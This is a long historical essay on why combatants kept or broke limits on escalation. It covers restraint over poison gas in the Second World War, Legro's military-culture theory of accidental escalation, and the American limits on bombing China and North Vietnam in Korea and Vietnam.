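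The threat of retaliation can deter only a country that is tempted to use gas, and in the first years of the war Germany had little reason to use it. *Poison Gas in War*, an article from the time in the New Republic, observed that mustard gas on the ground would have slowed the Germans' own advance. Gas shells would have clogged the supply lines of fast-moving columns, and gassed men needed intensive care. Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, said at Nuremberg that the army relied heavily on horses, which Allied retaliation would have crippled.

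Masks reduced the temptation further, since they limit what an attacker gains by using gas first. Britain had issued over 38 million to civilians by 1939, and Germany issued more than 28 million. But masks also reduce what an attacker loses when the enemy retaliates. Whether they strengthen a limit depends on which effect is larger, and that is hard to judge. Neither effect was complete, because mustard gas could still close roads and burn unprotected skin.

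Many officers disliked the weapon. The New York Review of Books describes American officers who found gas troublesome because it went where the wind took it, and indecisive because masks and protective clothing worked. British army officers remembered civilian chemists interfering in their battles during the First World War. The Royal Air Force did not want gas bombs to displace explosives and incendiaries. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the American navy, thought that no chemical in service matched high explosive "hit for hit and pound for pound".

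This explanation is weaker after 1943, when Germany was on the defensive, because gas is well suited to slowing an enemy who must land on a beach or pass through a valley. After the war, an American army specialist estimated that German gas could have delayed the Normandy landings by six months. But by the time of the landings, the Allies had command of the air over western Europe, so Germany also had far more to lose from a gas war than it had in 1940.

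### Incidents that governments let pass

A limit can also end by accident, as the submarine rules nearly did when the Athenia was sunk on the first day of the war. The limit on gas could have ended this way on many occasions. Legro describes most of those in the table, and Roosevelt's warning comes from American Heritage.

| Date | Incident | Response |
|---|---|---|
| September 1939 | Polish troops use mustard gas at the Jasło bridge | The German Foreign Ministry wants to publicise it, but General Halder, the army chief of staff, stops this |
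| Late 1940 | Reports reach London that Italy is preparing to use gas in Ethiopia | The War Office rejects a public threat and orders silence even if Italy goes ahead |
| Summer 1941 | Five German reports allege Soviet gas attacks; twelve soldiers have mustard wounds | German commanders concede that one gas bomb may have fallen and take no action |
| 1942 | Evidence accumulates that Japan is using gas in China | The British army prefers to ignore it, fearing for India; Roosevelt warns Japan |
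| December 1943 | German bombers hit an American ship carrying mustard bombs at Bari in Italy | The Allies censor the news, then prepare a statement that they will not use gas first |
| Early 1944 | A German shell hits an Allied gas store at Anzio, and the gas drifts towards German lines | The Allied commander explains the accident, and his German counterpart believes him |
| April 1945 | An accident at a German depot contaminates the surrounding twenty kilometres | The German high command suggests telling the Allies where its stocks are; Hitler refuses |

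Halder seems to have feared that publicity about Jasło would lead to a gas war, whereas Churchill answered the stray raid on London in 1940 by bombing Berlin.

Bari was the most dangerous of these accidents. The John Harvey carried 2,000 mustard gas bombs of a hundred pounds each, which the Allies wanted close to the front in case Germany used gas first. German intelligence could easily have read the cargo as preparation for an attack. Casualty counts differ widely. Weekly gives 83 dead and 617 injured from the gas, and The National Interest has almost the same figures but describes the dead as military personnel. Legro writes that some 1,000 civilians died as well as soldiers, many of them from contaminated water and air. The lower figures seem to come from military hospitals, while the higher one may include townspeople killed by ordinary bombs. The true number will probably remain unknown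 because censorship allowed medical reports to describe the wounds only in general terms.

The Anzio story deserves some caution because Weekly and Legro both take it from the same source, a wartime British official's recollection in a volume of conference papers published in 1968.

The rule against gas was clearer than the rule limiting attacks to military objectives, but governments still argued about what it covered. Shortly before the Normandy landings, Eisenhower, the Allied supreme commander, intended to use white phosphorus, which makes smoke but also burns people. The British chiefs of staff feared that using it mainly against soldiers would violate the Protocol and give Germany an excuse to use gas. Eisenhower refused to change his plans. When the question reached Churchill on 21 June, the first assault was over, and he apparently let it drop. Germany did not respond.

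### Churchill's minute of July 1944

In June 1944 Germany began firing V-1 flying bombs at London, and they soon killed about 2,700 people. The planners who advised the British chiefs of staff had already recommended against replying with gas, but on 6 July Churchill told the chiefs to reconsider. He wanted "a cold-blooded calculation" of how using gas would benefit Britain, and he spoke of drenching the cities of the Ruhr so that most of the population would need constant medical attention. He would use gas only if it was a matter of life or death for Britain or would shorten the war by a year.

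Churchill dismissed the moral objection to gas. He wrote that everybody had used it in the First World War without complaint from the Church, while bombing open cities, which was forbidden then, had since become routine. He called the change "simply a question of fashion". Anyone who accepted area bombing would have found this argument awkward to answer.

The planners gave him the calculation he had asked for. They concluded that gas would probably not be decisive and would take aircraft away from bombing German cities and industry, which they thought more effective. They also expected Germany to retaliate against England and perhaps elsewhere in Europe, and thought it might use gas on Allied prisoners. The planners did not know about tabun or sarin, so the case against gas was much stronger than they realised.

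Churchill was unconvinced but gave way, complaining that he could not prevail against "the parsons and the warriors at the same time". The remark suggests that he felt moral as well as military opposition, although the written reasons against using gas were almost all military. The planners also considered anthrax, which they thought might materially affect the war. They had to rule it out, partly because Britain depended on American supplies and would not have enough anthrax until well into 1945.

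*Preparing for Poison Warfare* (2017), a study of the British programme, argues that historians have not fully recognised how close the Allies came to large-scale gas warfare. The minute and the plans of 1940 support this. That year, Churchill told his colleagues that Britain should not hesitate to contaminate its own beaches with gas if the Germans landed. Britain would then have been the first to use gas, less than a year after its promise of September 1939.

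### The American proposal of 1945

In December 1943, William Porter, the head of the U.S. Army's Chemical Warfare Service, asked his superiors to start using gas. American forces had suffered more than 3,400 casualties in four days on the Pacific island of Tarawa. Porter argued that Japan could not retaliate effectively because the Americans controlled the air. Two newspapers agreed with him. Time's *Should the U.S. Use Gas?* reported on the shock this caused. About three quarters of Americans opposed using gas first.

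The army refused, mainly on military grounds. General Thomas Handy replied that using gas against Japan might lead Germany to use it in Europe, where the Allies were about to invade France. Germany's gas stocks thus protected Japan, although the two countries fought separate wars and Germany had made no threat on Japan's behalf. *United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II* argues more generally that American gas policy reflected the alliance that controlled it.

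George Marshall, the army chief of staff, wanted to use gas before the landing on Okinawa in the spring of 1945. He later said the main obstacle was British fear of a desperate German response. No record shows that he discussed it with Roosevelt, who died on 12 April.

Germany surrendered on 8 May. On 29 May, Marshall urged Stimson to consider using gas against Japanese troops fighting to the death in caves and bunkers. He suggested mustard gas to "drench them and sicken them", and argued that it was no less humane than phosphorus or flamethrowers. He did not want to use gas against civilians, and at the same meeting he proposed dropping the atomic bomb on a purely military target first.

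In June his planners wrote a paper in favour of gas. They expected only limited retaliation from Japan, chiefly against civilians in China, Manchuria and Korea. Public support for gas had risen to nearly 40 per cent, and they thought "a program of education" would persuade the rest. William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, replied on 20 June that Roosevelt had categorically ruled out first use. In 1944 Leahy had told Roosevelt that gas and germ warfare would violate every Christian ethic he had heard of.

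Marshall apparently never took the proposal to Truman. A paper for the Potsdam conference in July said that only the highest level could decide to use gas, because the Allies might object. This approval rule helped preserve the restraint, since officers who wanted gas could not start using it locally and seek consent afterwards. Japan's order for southern China, by contrast, had given an army commander permission in advance. The atomic bombings and Japan's surrender in August came before the planned November invasion, so Truman never had to decide whether to use gas.

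### Deterrence or stigma

Historians and political scientists disagree about what restrained these governments. Standard references on the role of threats include Moon's *Chemical weapons and deterrence* (1984) and Frederic Brown's *Chemical Warfare: A Study in Restraints* (1968). Richard Price's *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* is the best-known statement of the opposing view, that gas carried a stigma which affected decisions whatever the enemy could do. Weekly ranks fear of retaliation first among the restraints and law last. EuropeNow's 2024 review of *Holding Their Breath*, Marion Dorsey's history of Allied policy, similarly concludes that leaders might cite law while acting on other motives.

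The choice of victims suggests that deterrence explains the restraint. Ethiopia and China could not retaliate with gas, and Japan's orders on using it became stricter as it approached enemies who could. But the stigma against gas also protected some people more than others. In 1919 Churchill wrote that he was "strongly in favor of using poisoned gas against uncivilised tribes", though he added that it need not be the deadliest kind. If European governments thought the ban mattered less outside their own circle, Ethiopia would have been vulnerable whether deterrence or stigma explains the restraint.

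Michaels raises the best objection to the view that deterrence kept Germany from using gas. Germany did not gas Poland in 1939, Norway, Belgium and the Netherlands in 1940, or Greece and Yugoslavia in 1941, although none of them could have retaliated in kind and Britain had not promised to retaliate for them. He thinks Germany most likely held back because it feared alienating world opinion, setting off a chemical arms race and opening the way for Britain or another enemy to use gas. The last fear is hard to separate from ordinary deterrence. Germany was at war with Britain during all these campaigns, except for the first two days in Poland, and using gas against a British ally would have released Britain from its promise not to use gas. Germany was also winning quickly without gas, so the early campaigns are weaker evidence of stigma than they seem.

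The two explanations make different predictions for 1945. A simple theory of deterrence implies that losers break limits late in a war, so Germany should have used gas in its last months. Instead, the army gave its chemical stocks priority on scarce transport so that no accident would give the Allies a pretext. This is evidence that officers feared retaliation, but they expected to outlive the regime and had families in the cities. Brown suggests that Hitler may have ordered gas attacks near the end and that his subordinates did not carry them out, though the evidence for such an order is slight. If he did order them, the threat of retaliation still deterred the people who would have had to obey after it had stopped deterring him.

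Stigma explains the German case less easily. A regime that was gassing civilians until late 1944 had no general horror of the weapon, although individual officers may have. It explains American restraint better. Once Germany had surrendered and Japan could hardly retaliate, deterrence gave the United States little reason to avoid gas. Marshall proposed considering it within three weeks of the German surrender, which suggests that fear of German retaliation had been a major reason for holding back. Yet he still faced Leahy's objections, the late President Roosevelt's public promise not to use gas first, and opposition from a majority of voters. An army report considered whether the United States could invent a Japanese attack as an excuse, something nobody had sought before firebombing Tokyo, and concluded that the deception would probably not stay hidden for long.

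Thomas Dolan, another political scientist, qualifies the argument from stigma. He argues that leaders won't break a taboo for convenience, but may do so when they think something else they hold sacred is at stake. This fits Churchill's readiness to use gas on a German landing force in 1940, and his first condition for using it in 1944, that it be a matter of life or death. It fits less well with Churchill's second condition, that gas would shorten the war by a year, because that gain can be weighed against others.

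The lives of American soldiers may have been a value of that kind for Marshall, but he described gas as useful and never as necessary. According to American Heritage, heavy losses in an invasion of Japan might have pushed Truman to use gas, which already had growing public support. The limit would then have failed between the main powers too, against an enemy that produced about an eighteenth as much gas as the United States and had no good way to deliver it.

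## Military culture and the competing explanations

Many British and German officers disliked gas before anyone threatened them with it. Legro builds a general theory on such attitudes, arguing that a restraint tends to survive when the armed service that would have to break it does not want to fight that way, and to fail when the service does. Most earlier work on escalation looked for causes in relations between states, such as the military balance or the laws of war.

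Military culture is an armed service's dominant beliefs about the right way to fight a war. The idea comes from management research. Japanese firms did better than Western firms with very similar formal structures, and many scholars attributed the difference to shared assumptions about how to work. Navies and air forces also have similar structures across countries, yet the British and German services behaved very differently in 1939 and 1940.

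### How beliefs turn into decisions

A culture can outlast the people who started it because it affects who gets promoted. Trenchard was known for keeping only officers who agreed with him, and the young RAF founded a staff college, a cadet college and technical schools that taught his belief in the bomber offensive. Spending also helps a culture last, because a service funds the methods it believes in, those methods improve, and the neglected ones come to look impractical.

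By the time a war begins, these beliefs have shaped training and equipment. Dönitz taught his U-boat crews to be aggressive and never miss an opportunity. Their training covered so little about telling lawful targets from unlawful ones that the navy had to explain the procedure on the eve of war. German submarines had listening gear designed for attacking shipping, while the gear on British submarines was designed for attacking other submarines. Germany required even its heavy bombers to be able to dive, which made them worse at strategic bombing (attacks on cities and industry far behind the front).

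Intelligence can suffer too. In 1940 the RAF's intelligence staff claimed that its raids were greatly affecting German morale, which Legro thinks was mostly wishful. The Royal Navy thought so little of the submarine that it never tested its sonar properly, and so failed to see how easily a U-boat might escape detection.

All of this limits the options that reach political leaders. At the end of the First World War, Churchill doubted that terrorising civilians could bring victory. In the 1930s he argued for air defences, and in September 1939 he cited the Spanish Civil War as a reason to think that aircraft would not change the essentials of war. When he became prime minister in May 1940, he found few air plans besides the bomber offensive, which the air staff was lobbying for. By late June he was arguing that air power would cause Hitler "possibly decisive difficulties". Legro concludes that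 the RAF's planning caused Churchill's change of opinion rather than resulting from it. The collapse of France in the same weeks would have pushed him that way anyway. The RAF's plans still left Churchill other choices. Legro notes that Britain could also have used its aircraft against German invasion preparations or to protect shipping.

Leaders depend on a service most when it alone has the relevant expertise, when its work is complicated and when there is little time to change plans. All three conditions are common in wartime.

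Culture also affects how a government treats an accident. In a service that favours the forbidden method, officers stress the enemy's guilt, publicise the incident and point out the advantages of responding. Officers who dislike the method keep the news quiet, accept doubtful explanations and try to reassure the enemy. Legro finds the same difference in how Germany disciplined its men. Germany sent the crews who bombed London by mistake in August 1940 to the infantry, but gave Lemp only a minimal rebuke for sinking the Athenia. However, Germany was also denying responsibility for the Athenia, and a severe punishment might have exposed the lie.

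### Four accounts and seven cases

Legro compares his theory with three others. The first is friction, Carl von Clausewitz's term for the countless small things that go wrong in war. Legro infers from it that accidental escalation is most likely when operations are complex, fighting is intense and information is poor. His example is the failed American attempt to rescue hostages from Iran in 1980, in which one helicopter had to land because a crew member had left a flak jacket or duffel bag over a cooling unit.

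The second explanation is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe. During a war, it makes escalation likely when striking first brings a large advantage, or when a side that waits may lose the chance to strike at all. By this logic, the risk of escalation to gas should have been very high. General Ochsner, who headed German chemical warfare, believed that an attacker who chose the time and place had a clear advantage even over a well-prepared defender.

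The third account, standard organisation theory, holds that all armed services want autonomy, growth and certainty, and prefer to attack. Once a war has started, they want to use everything they have, so escalation is likely wherever a service has developed routines for using a weapon.

The table gives Legro's own scoring. "Yes" in a prediction column means that column's account leads him to expect an accident or unintended escalation, and "yes" in the last column means that one occurred.

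| Case | Friction | Security dilemma | Standard organisation theory | Military culture | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines: the British boat Triton sinks another British submarine, the Oxley | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Submarines: the British boat Salmon meets the liner Bremen | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Submarines: Germany | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bombing: Britain | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
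| Bombing: Germany | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Gas: Britain | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Gas: Germany | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Military culture gets all seven rows right, standard organisation theory gets three, and friction and the security dilemma get two each. But answering "no" in every row would get four right, more than any of the three rivals, so outperforming them is less decisive than it looks.

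Some of the entries are also debatable. The sinking of the Oxley on 10 September 1939 was a mistake, but it broke no restraint. Legro includes it because British submariners had a tradition of hunting other submarines, and their admiral had asked the day before to use submarines more in that role. A single accident is at most weak evidence of the kind of accident a service is prone to.

According to Legro, the security dilemma should not have caused escalation at sea, because a submarine lost nothing by waiting to identify its target. But a captain who surfaced to stop and search a ship put his boat in danger, and Legro concedes in a footnote that the rules made submarines more vulnerable. Changing both clear submarine predictions to "yes" would still leave the security dilemma with two correct predictions, because it would then be right about the German case and wrong about the Bremen.

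A more serious problem is that the table has no column for fear of retaliation or for military usefulness. Legro leaves out how governments weigh the pros and cons of escalating because he is studying escalation they do not want, and a government that weighed its interests would have no reason to escalate by accident. That is reasonable for explaining how accidents begin, but he considers the response to an accident more important than its origin, and a response is a deliberate choice. Churchill, for example, chose to bomb Berlin after a German raid on London that may have been accidental.

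*Cooperation under Fire* extends the theory to deliberate decisions. It asks how states at war come to want restraint or escalation, and argues that the cultures of their military bureaucracies explain this better than the balance of power or international norms do.

### Whether stronger norms lasted longer

In a 1997 article, *Which Norms Matter?*, Legro tested the influence of norms separately. A norm is a shared standard of proper conduct, whether or not a treaty contains it. Legro judged the strength of each norm by three criteria that do not depend on whether states kept it during the war, because it would be circular to infer a norm's strength from states' obedience and then explain their obedience by its strength. Specificity is how clearly the norm defines what it allows and forbids. Durability is how long it has been in effect and how well it has survived earlier challenges. Concordance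 is how widely states accept it in treaties and diplomacy.

The submarine rules rank first by these criteria, the rules on gas second and those on bombing last. The submarine rules set out a definite procedure, and governments had reaffirmed them only three years before the war. The Geneva Protocol was fairly clear as well, but Italy had broken it in Ethiopia, and neither the United States nor Japan had ratified it. No treaty covered bombing, and the term "military objective" had no settled meaning.

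If stronger norms last longer, the weakest of the three limits should have failed first and the strongest last. The ranking is right for one of the three pairs. The limit on gas outlasted the limit on bombing, but the submarine rules, ranked strongest, failed first.

Durability is the hardest criterion to judge. Germany had openly abandoned the submarine rules in 1917, so they had arguably survived challenges no better than the ban on gas. Ranking the gas ban first would raise the score to two out of three. But the submarine rules would still rank above the limit on bombing, the vaguest and least accepted of the three, even though they failed about seven months before it did.

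The test shows that a norm's strength did not determine how long states kept it. The test is less suited to detecting whether norms influenced how states broke them. For example, Germany spared passenger liners longer than cargo ships and falsified its logs to hide attacks on neutrals. These actions would have made little sense if nobody outside Germany had cared about the rules.

### Whether the evidence for culture is independent

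The theory has a similar problem with circular reasoning. If a historian infers a navy's culture from the methods it used, that culture cannot then explain why the navy used them. Legro says that researchers can identify a culture from doctrine, planning papers, correspondence, internal exercises, memoirs and interviews. Much of his evidence predates the war, including Trenchard's doctrine and the U-boat service's training. But some of it, such as the RAF's claims about German morale, comes from the same months as the decisions it is meant to explain.

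The RAF's attitude to gas shows that military culture can be used to explain either restraint or escalation. A service that hoped to break civilian morale with massive attacks might easily have welcomed gas, and Legro accepts that the RAF's thinking was more compatible with it than the army's was. He argues that the RAF lacked interest because the army controlled the development of gas weapons, and because airmen did not want to lose money or bomb loads intended for explosives and incendiaries. This is plausible, but if Britain had gassed the Ruhr in 1944, the RAF's belief in attacking morale would have explained that equally well.

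The British army is a better case for him. It was a loose collection of regiments that looked down on technical officers, and it made the Director of Artillery responsible for gas, though his gunners seemed more interested in their horses than in gas. This evidence doesn't depend on what Britain did with gas after 1939.

Another doubt is that a military's culture may merely reflect its country's circumstances. Britain imported its food and had the stronger surface fleet, so it had good reason to despise submarine attacks on trade. If the Royal Navy's beliefs came only from this position, geography would explain British restraint and culture would add nothing. Legro answers this well with the case of Japan, the navy's main expected enemy until the late 1930s. Japan was an island country very vulnerable to attacks on its trade, and Britain could not afford the battleships to fight it in the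 Pacific. These circumstances favoured a blockade by submarines, which were cheaper, but the navy's beliefs kept it from ever seriously considering one.

### The dispute over the Luftwaffe

Legro argues that Germany showed restraint in the spring of 1940 because its air force saw its main task as helping the army. Williamson Murray, a historian of the Luftwaffe, argues that German airmen did emphasize strategic bombing. If he is right, the British and German air forces were more alike than Legro's theory allows, and culture can't explain why one escalated and the other didn't.

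Legro replies that some German officers believed in strategic bombing, but that they never dominated the service as their British counterparts did. He points to German instructions of 1935, plans of May 1939 for operations in the east and the directive of July 1940 for invading England. German planning consistently ranked the destruction of enemy air power first, support for the army and navy second, and tasks that might count as strategic bombing third.

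These documents support his view of the Luftwaffe's priorities. They do not show that it opposed bombing cities, since officers may still be willing to carry out a task that ranks third. When Hitler ordered retaliation in September 1940, the Luftwaffe bombed London night after night. The table scores Germany as restrained because it covers only the response to the British raids that began in May. Culture may help explain why Germany was slow to retaliate, but it did not stop the campaign that followed.

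### Tests outside Britain and Germany

All seven rows concern Britain or Germany, so other countries provide a fairer test of Legro's theory. He writes that between the wars the United States, like Britain, ignored the submarine despite its potential value against Japan. On his theory, the American navy should have been slow to attack merchant ships without warning, but it ordered unrestricted submarine warfare on the first day of the war with Japan. Legro could reply that his article concerns accidents and that this order was deliberate, but the order would still count against the broader claim in his book, which is about what states want.

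The British navy eventually departed from its culture too. It kept the submarine rules for months after Germany had largely abandoned them, as the theory predicts for a service that disliked attacks on trade. But it gave them up once the invasion of Norway brought valuable targets. Legro mentions this in a footnote but not in the table, where the only British submarine cases are the Oxley and the Bremen.

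The American air force believed in precise daylight attacks on industry, but it turned to burning Japanese cities after those attacks produced disappointing results. Some of its planners had favoured incendiaries for years, so a defender of the cultural theory could argue that a minority belief had gained influence. However, the theory is hard to refute if its defenders can cite either the dominant belief or a minority one. The simpler explanation is that commanders changed their method because the preferred one was failing.

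In 1945 the American army's chief of staff proposed considering gas, despite Roosevelt's policy against first use. Many American officers disliked gas, so the army's culture may still have been hostile to it. But the military culture theory gives a service's preferences a large part in the outcome, and here the clearest obstacle was the late president's policy.

In Legro's own account, the German army was sceptical of gas in the First World War, and the weapon's supporters persuaded it to try gas by promising to break the stalemate in the trenches. Gas suited German tactics poorly because it slowed movement and made soldiers less aggressive. The hostility to gas that he finds in 1939 therefore came partly from this experience. When beliefs follow experience so closely, it is difficult to separate culture from military usefulness as explanations.

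### What culture adds in each case

The bombing of 1940 is the strongest case for the theory. Churchill thought in early May that Germany had the stronger air force, so fear of retaliation should have held Britain back more than Germany. But Britain began strategic raids in May, and Germany did not respond in kind until September. Military usefulness partly explains this, because German bombers were needed in France and Britain badly needed some way to hurt Germany. However, the RAF had promoted a bomber offensive for two decades before the crisis in France. Hitler's hope for peace with Britain also helps explain German restraint, but the restraint outlasted that hope. The beliefs of the two air forces explain the difference between British and German behavior better than fear of retaliation or military usefulness does.

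They explain the later bombing less well. Britain turned to bombing whole districts partly because its crews couldn't hit anything smaller, and the German attacks on London followed British raids on Berlin.

Military culture and fear of retaliation both predict that Britain and Germany would not use gas against each other, so most of the evidence fits both explanations. When German investigators decided that the Polish command had not ordered the use of gas at Jasło, Ochsner called the finding "a great relief to us". He could have said that because he disliked gas or because he feared a gas war. Legro's best evidence for the role of culture comes from Asia. In 1942 the British army ignored reports that Japan was using gas in China because it feared a Japanese attack on India. Legro considers India no longer at risk by 1944, but the chiefs of staff still refused to accept that Japan had used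 gas. Fear for India can't explain that later refusal, though fear of gas spreading to Europe might, since Germany could still have used it there.

Military culture may explain why both armies were so ready to excuse accidents. Fear of retaliation better explains why Italy and Japan used gas against enemies who could not respond in kind, and why Japan was more careful where a Western power might do so. That fear could produce this pattern even if neither country's army disliked gas.

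At sea, culture best explains the decisions of individual captains. Lemp fired on the liner Athenia in clear weather against repeated orders, while the captain of the Salmon surfaced to stop a liner he could lawfully have torpedoed. The two men had trained in navies with very different ideas of what submarines were for. However, Lemp's attack could also have been one captain's misjudgement, and the Salmon's captain may have held back because British captains had strict orders to obey the law.

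Military usefulness explains governments' policies at sea better than culture does. Germany, Britain and the United States had different naval cultures, yet all three abandoned the submarine rules. Britain and the United States did so when they had valuable targets and little to fear from retaliation. Germany did so in steps, as it came to judge the risk from neutrals acceptable, although its U-boat service had wanted a war on trade from the start.

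## Limits on escalation in Korea and Vietnam

Restraints can survive even when the armed services don't want them, as the American limits in Korea and Vietnam did. Many commanders thought these limits wrong and pressed to have them lifted, and no treaty or exchange of pledges required them. Yet American presidents never authorised the bombing of China, an invasion of North Vietnam or the use of nuclear weapons in either war.

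### The Manchurian sanctuary

North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. By the autumn, a United Nations force under the American general Douglas MacArthur had driven the North Korean army back towards the Yalu, the river that separates Korea from Manchuria, in north-eastern China. In October about 180,000 Chinese soldiers crossed the river to fight the UN force. Manchuria then became a sanctuary, meaning territory that one side does not attack even though the enemy uses it for the war.

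On 5 November MacArthur ordered his air force to destroy the Korean ends of all the Yalu bridges without asking Washington first. According to the official history, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy* (Schnabel and Watson 1998), civilian leaders learned of the raid about three hours before take-off, because an air force general had told his own service chief. They halted it, partly because they had promised to consult Britain before doing anything that might affect Manchuria. After MacArthur protested that more Americans would die with every hour of delay, President Truman let the raid go ahead.

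The Joint Chiefs of Staff then allowed MacArthur to attack the "Korean end of Yalu bridges" but not dams or power plants along the river. His pilots had to take extreme care to avoid Manchurian airspace, so they could approach the bridges from only a few directions. By 5 December they had cut four of the twelve bridges. The Chinese put up pontoon bridges, the river froze, and large numbers of their troops had crossed before the raids began.

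Bombing only the Korean half of the Yalu bridges made little military sense, but it showed China clearly where the attack stopped. The river was the kind of conspicuous line Schelling described, because pilots, anti-aircraft gunners and both governments could all see it.

Washington nearly relaxed the limit to allow "hot pursuit". Jet fighters based in Manchuria were attacking American aircraft and escaping across the Yalu. The Joint Chiefs, the Secretaries of State and Defense and Truman himself all favoured letting pilots follow them six or eight miles into China. On 13 November 1950 the State Department sounded out Britain, Canada, Australia, France and the Netherlands. All five objected, and Schnabel and Watson report that the enemy's air attacks never became heavy enough for Washington to raise the matter again. Some American pilots later admitted crossing the river anyway, but neither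 side treated these flights as ending the limit.

The sanctuary in Manchuria was also conditional. According to a history that Korean War Online reproduces, the State Department wanted the French prime minister, René Pleven, to know that the United States would bomb the bases there if large-scale air attacks on UN troops came from them.

### MacArthur's dismissal and the enemy's restraint

A much larger Chinese offensive in late November drove the UN forces out of North Korea. MacArthur then wanted to blockade China, bomb its industry and bring in Chinese Nationalist troops from Taiwan. In March 1951, while Truman was preparing a ceasefire proposal, MacArthur publicly threatened to extend the war to China. On 5 April a Republican leader in Congress read out a letter in which MacArthur criticised the policy of limited war. Truman dismissed him on 11 April with the agreement of the Joint Chiefs,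 as much for his public defiance as for the strategy he favoured. His removal ended the most serious campaign inside the government to widen the war.

MacArthur complained that only the enemy had a sanctuary. General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, disagreed in closed testimony to the Senate. He thought the existing limits favoured the Americans because the enemy was not bombing their troops, ports or supply depots. Most UN supplies came through the crowded port of Pusan, and American bombers flew from bases in Japan.

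It is hard to tell how much restraint limited communist air attacks on South Korea. The Chinese and Soviet fighters had a short range, and American bombing kept them from using airfields in North Korea. Small communist biplanes did raid airfields near Seoul at night. But by late 1952 there were jet bombers in Manchuria that could have flown further, and they never attacked Pusan. The communist side had good reason to fear retaliation against Manchuria if they did.

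Rosemary Foot's history of the American debate, *The Wrong War* (1985), describes a government that considered widening the Korean War several times. Fear of Soviet intervention and pressure from allies helped hold it back. Peeler's diffuse reciprocity may have mattered, since allies could punish Washington for escalating by withdrawing their support, even if China had no way to punish it.

### The air war that both governments concealed

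Soviet pilots fought American pilots over north-western Korea from November 1950. They flew jets with Chinese or North Korean markings and had orders not to fly over the sea or near the front, where the Americans might capture them. Arbitter (2020), in *Book Review*, notes that American officials knew about the pilots and helped keep their involvement secret. According to Lawfare, the United States kept the secret until it declassified intelligence documents half a century later.

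The American political scientist Austin Carson centred *Secret Wars* (2018) on this puzzle, after testing his explanation on Korea in *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015). He argues that both governments feared they might be unable to resist pressure to escalate. If the public had learned that Soviet pilots were killing Americans, Truman would have faced demands to retaliate. ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* describes the secrecy as protection from "hawkish publics". Paul Nitze, who headed policy planning at the State Department, later gave much the same reason for the American silence.

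In terms of the repeated game, the United States noticed the violation but hid it to avoid having to retaliate. The War Office's silence about Italian gas in 1940 served a similar purpose. The United States may also have wanted to protect its intelligence sources, so concealment alone does not prove Carson's explanation. But protecting sources can hardly be the whole reason, because it could have publicised the pilots' presence without revealing how it knew.

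### What the limits in Korea left out

On 5 November, MacArthur ordered his air force to destroy not just bridges but, with a few exceptions, every factory, city and village between the front and the Yalu, using incendiaries as well as explosives. He told his political adviser that he wanted to stop the enemy living off the country. Schnabel and Watson record objections from Washington about the strip along the border and the risk of a wider war, but none about destroying the towns.

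The United States largely refrained from fire raids on cities in the first months of the Korean War, but abandoned that limit when China intervened. One of the first targets was Sinuiju, where the North Korean government had taken refuge. A press report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, puts the bomb load for that raid at 650 tons. The US Air Force estimated that by the armistice of July 1953 it had destroyed at least half of the built-up area in 18 of North Korea's 22 largest cities.

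Other exemptions lapsed later. In June 1952 American aircraft attacked the hydroelectric plants, including the one at Suiho on the Yalu that MacArthur and the Joint Chiefs had spared in 1950. On 13 May 1953 fighter-bombers breached the Toksan irrigation dam, north of Pyongyang, and the flood washed away railway track, roads and rice fields. American aircraft then attacked several more dams. Mark Clodfelter's *The Limits of Air Power* (1989) describes how air planners had wanted to destroy the rice crop. Their commander had doubts about attacking food directly and approved the first raids as attacks on railways. Britain had similarly relabelled its targets when it began bombing whole districts.

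North Korea could not retaliate against American cities, and neither China nor the Soviet Union made its own limits depend on North Korean cities being spared. The limits that lasted covered territory where bombing might have brought a great power into the war, and they did little to protect people living where the war was already being fought.

### The lines in Vietnam

In Vietnam the United States was defending the South against communist insurgents and, increasingly, North Vietnamese troops. President Lyndon Johnson sent half a million Americans there but forbade them to invade the North. *To Hanoi and Back* (Thompson 2000), an air force history, attributes this to fear of another Chinese intervention like the one in Korea. For the same reason, the United States made little use of B-52 heavy bombers against the North until the end of the war.

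Fighter-bombers attacked North Vietnam from March 1965 to October 1968 in a campaign called Rolling Thunder. *Rolling Thunder and the Law of War* (Parks, 1982) describes the areas the White House kept under special control. Time's *The War* adds that the president had to authorize raids near China.

| Area | Extent | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese border | 30 miles deep in the west, 25 miles in the east | Attacks needed the president's permission |
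| Around Hanoi | Within 30 miles | White House approval; limited authority to strike again |
| Centre of Hanoi | Within 10 miles | White House approval, harder to get; no authority to strike again |
| Around Haiphong, the main port | Within 10 miles | As for the outer zone at Hanoi |
| Centre of Haiphong | Within 4 miles | As for the inner zone at Hanoi |
| Phuc Yen, the main jet airfield | Within 10 miles, from July 1965 | The White House did not approve an attack on the airfield until 24 October 1967 |

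The zones had more than one purpose. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Sanctuaries and Bombing Halts* attributes them to the wish to keep China and the Soviet Union out of the war. Parks, a military lawyer, thinks the zones around the two cities existed mainly to reduce civilian deaths. He argues that the law of war required very few of these limits. Johnson and his Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, rejected the Joint Chiefs' list of 94 proposed targets outside populated areas, even though the Defense Department's chief lawyer had approved it.

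The United States did not set out to breach the dikes that kept the Red River from flooding the crowded delta. But in January 1966 a senior Pentagon official, John McNaughton, suggested studying the destruction of locks and dams to flood the rice, then offering food at the conference table. Parks's claim that neither officers nor civilians seriously proposed breaching the dikes is therefore too strong.

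### China's warnings and its troops

In October 1950 the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, warned through India's ambassador that China would fight if American troops crossed into North Korea. Washington did not believe him. In April 1965 he tried again through Pakistan's president, Ayub Khan. According to the summary of their talk in the History and Public Policy Program's *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and Muhammad Ayub Khan* (1965), Zhou promised that China would not start a war with the United States but would resist to the end if the Americans extended the war to China.

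In the Wilson Center's *Discussion between Zhou Enlai, Nguyen Van Hieu and Nguyen Thi Binh* (1965), Zhou told his Vietnamese visitors that he had given Ayub Khan a four-sentence message to carry to Washington. Johnson then postponed Ayub Khan's visit, and China sent the message through British diplomats at the end of May. It combined a threat with a reassurance, and both were necessary. The Americans would have had no reason to hold back if China was going to fight whatever they did.

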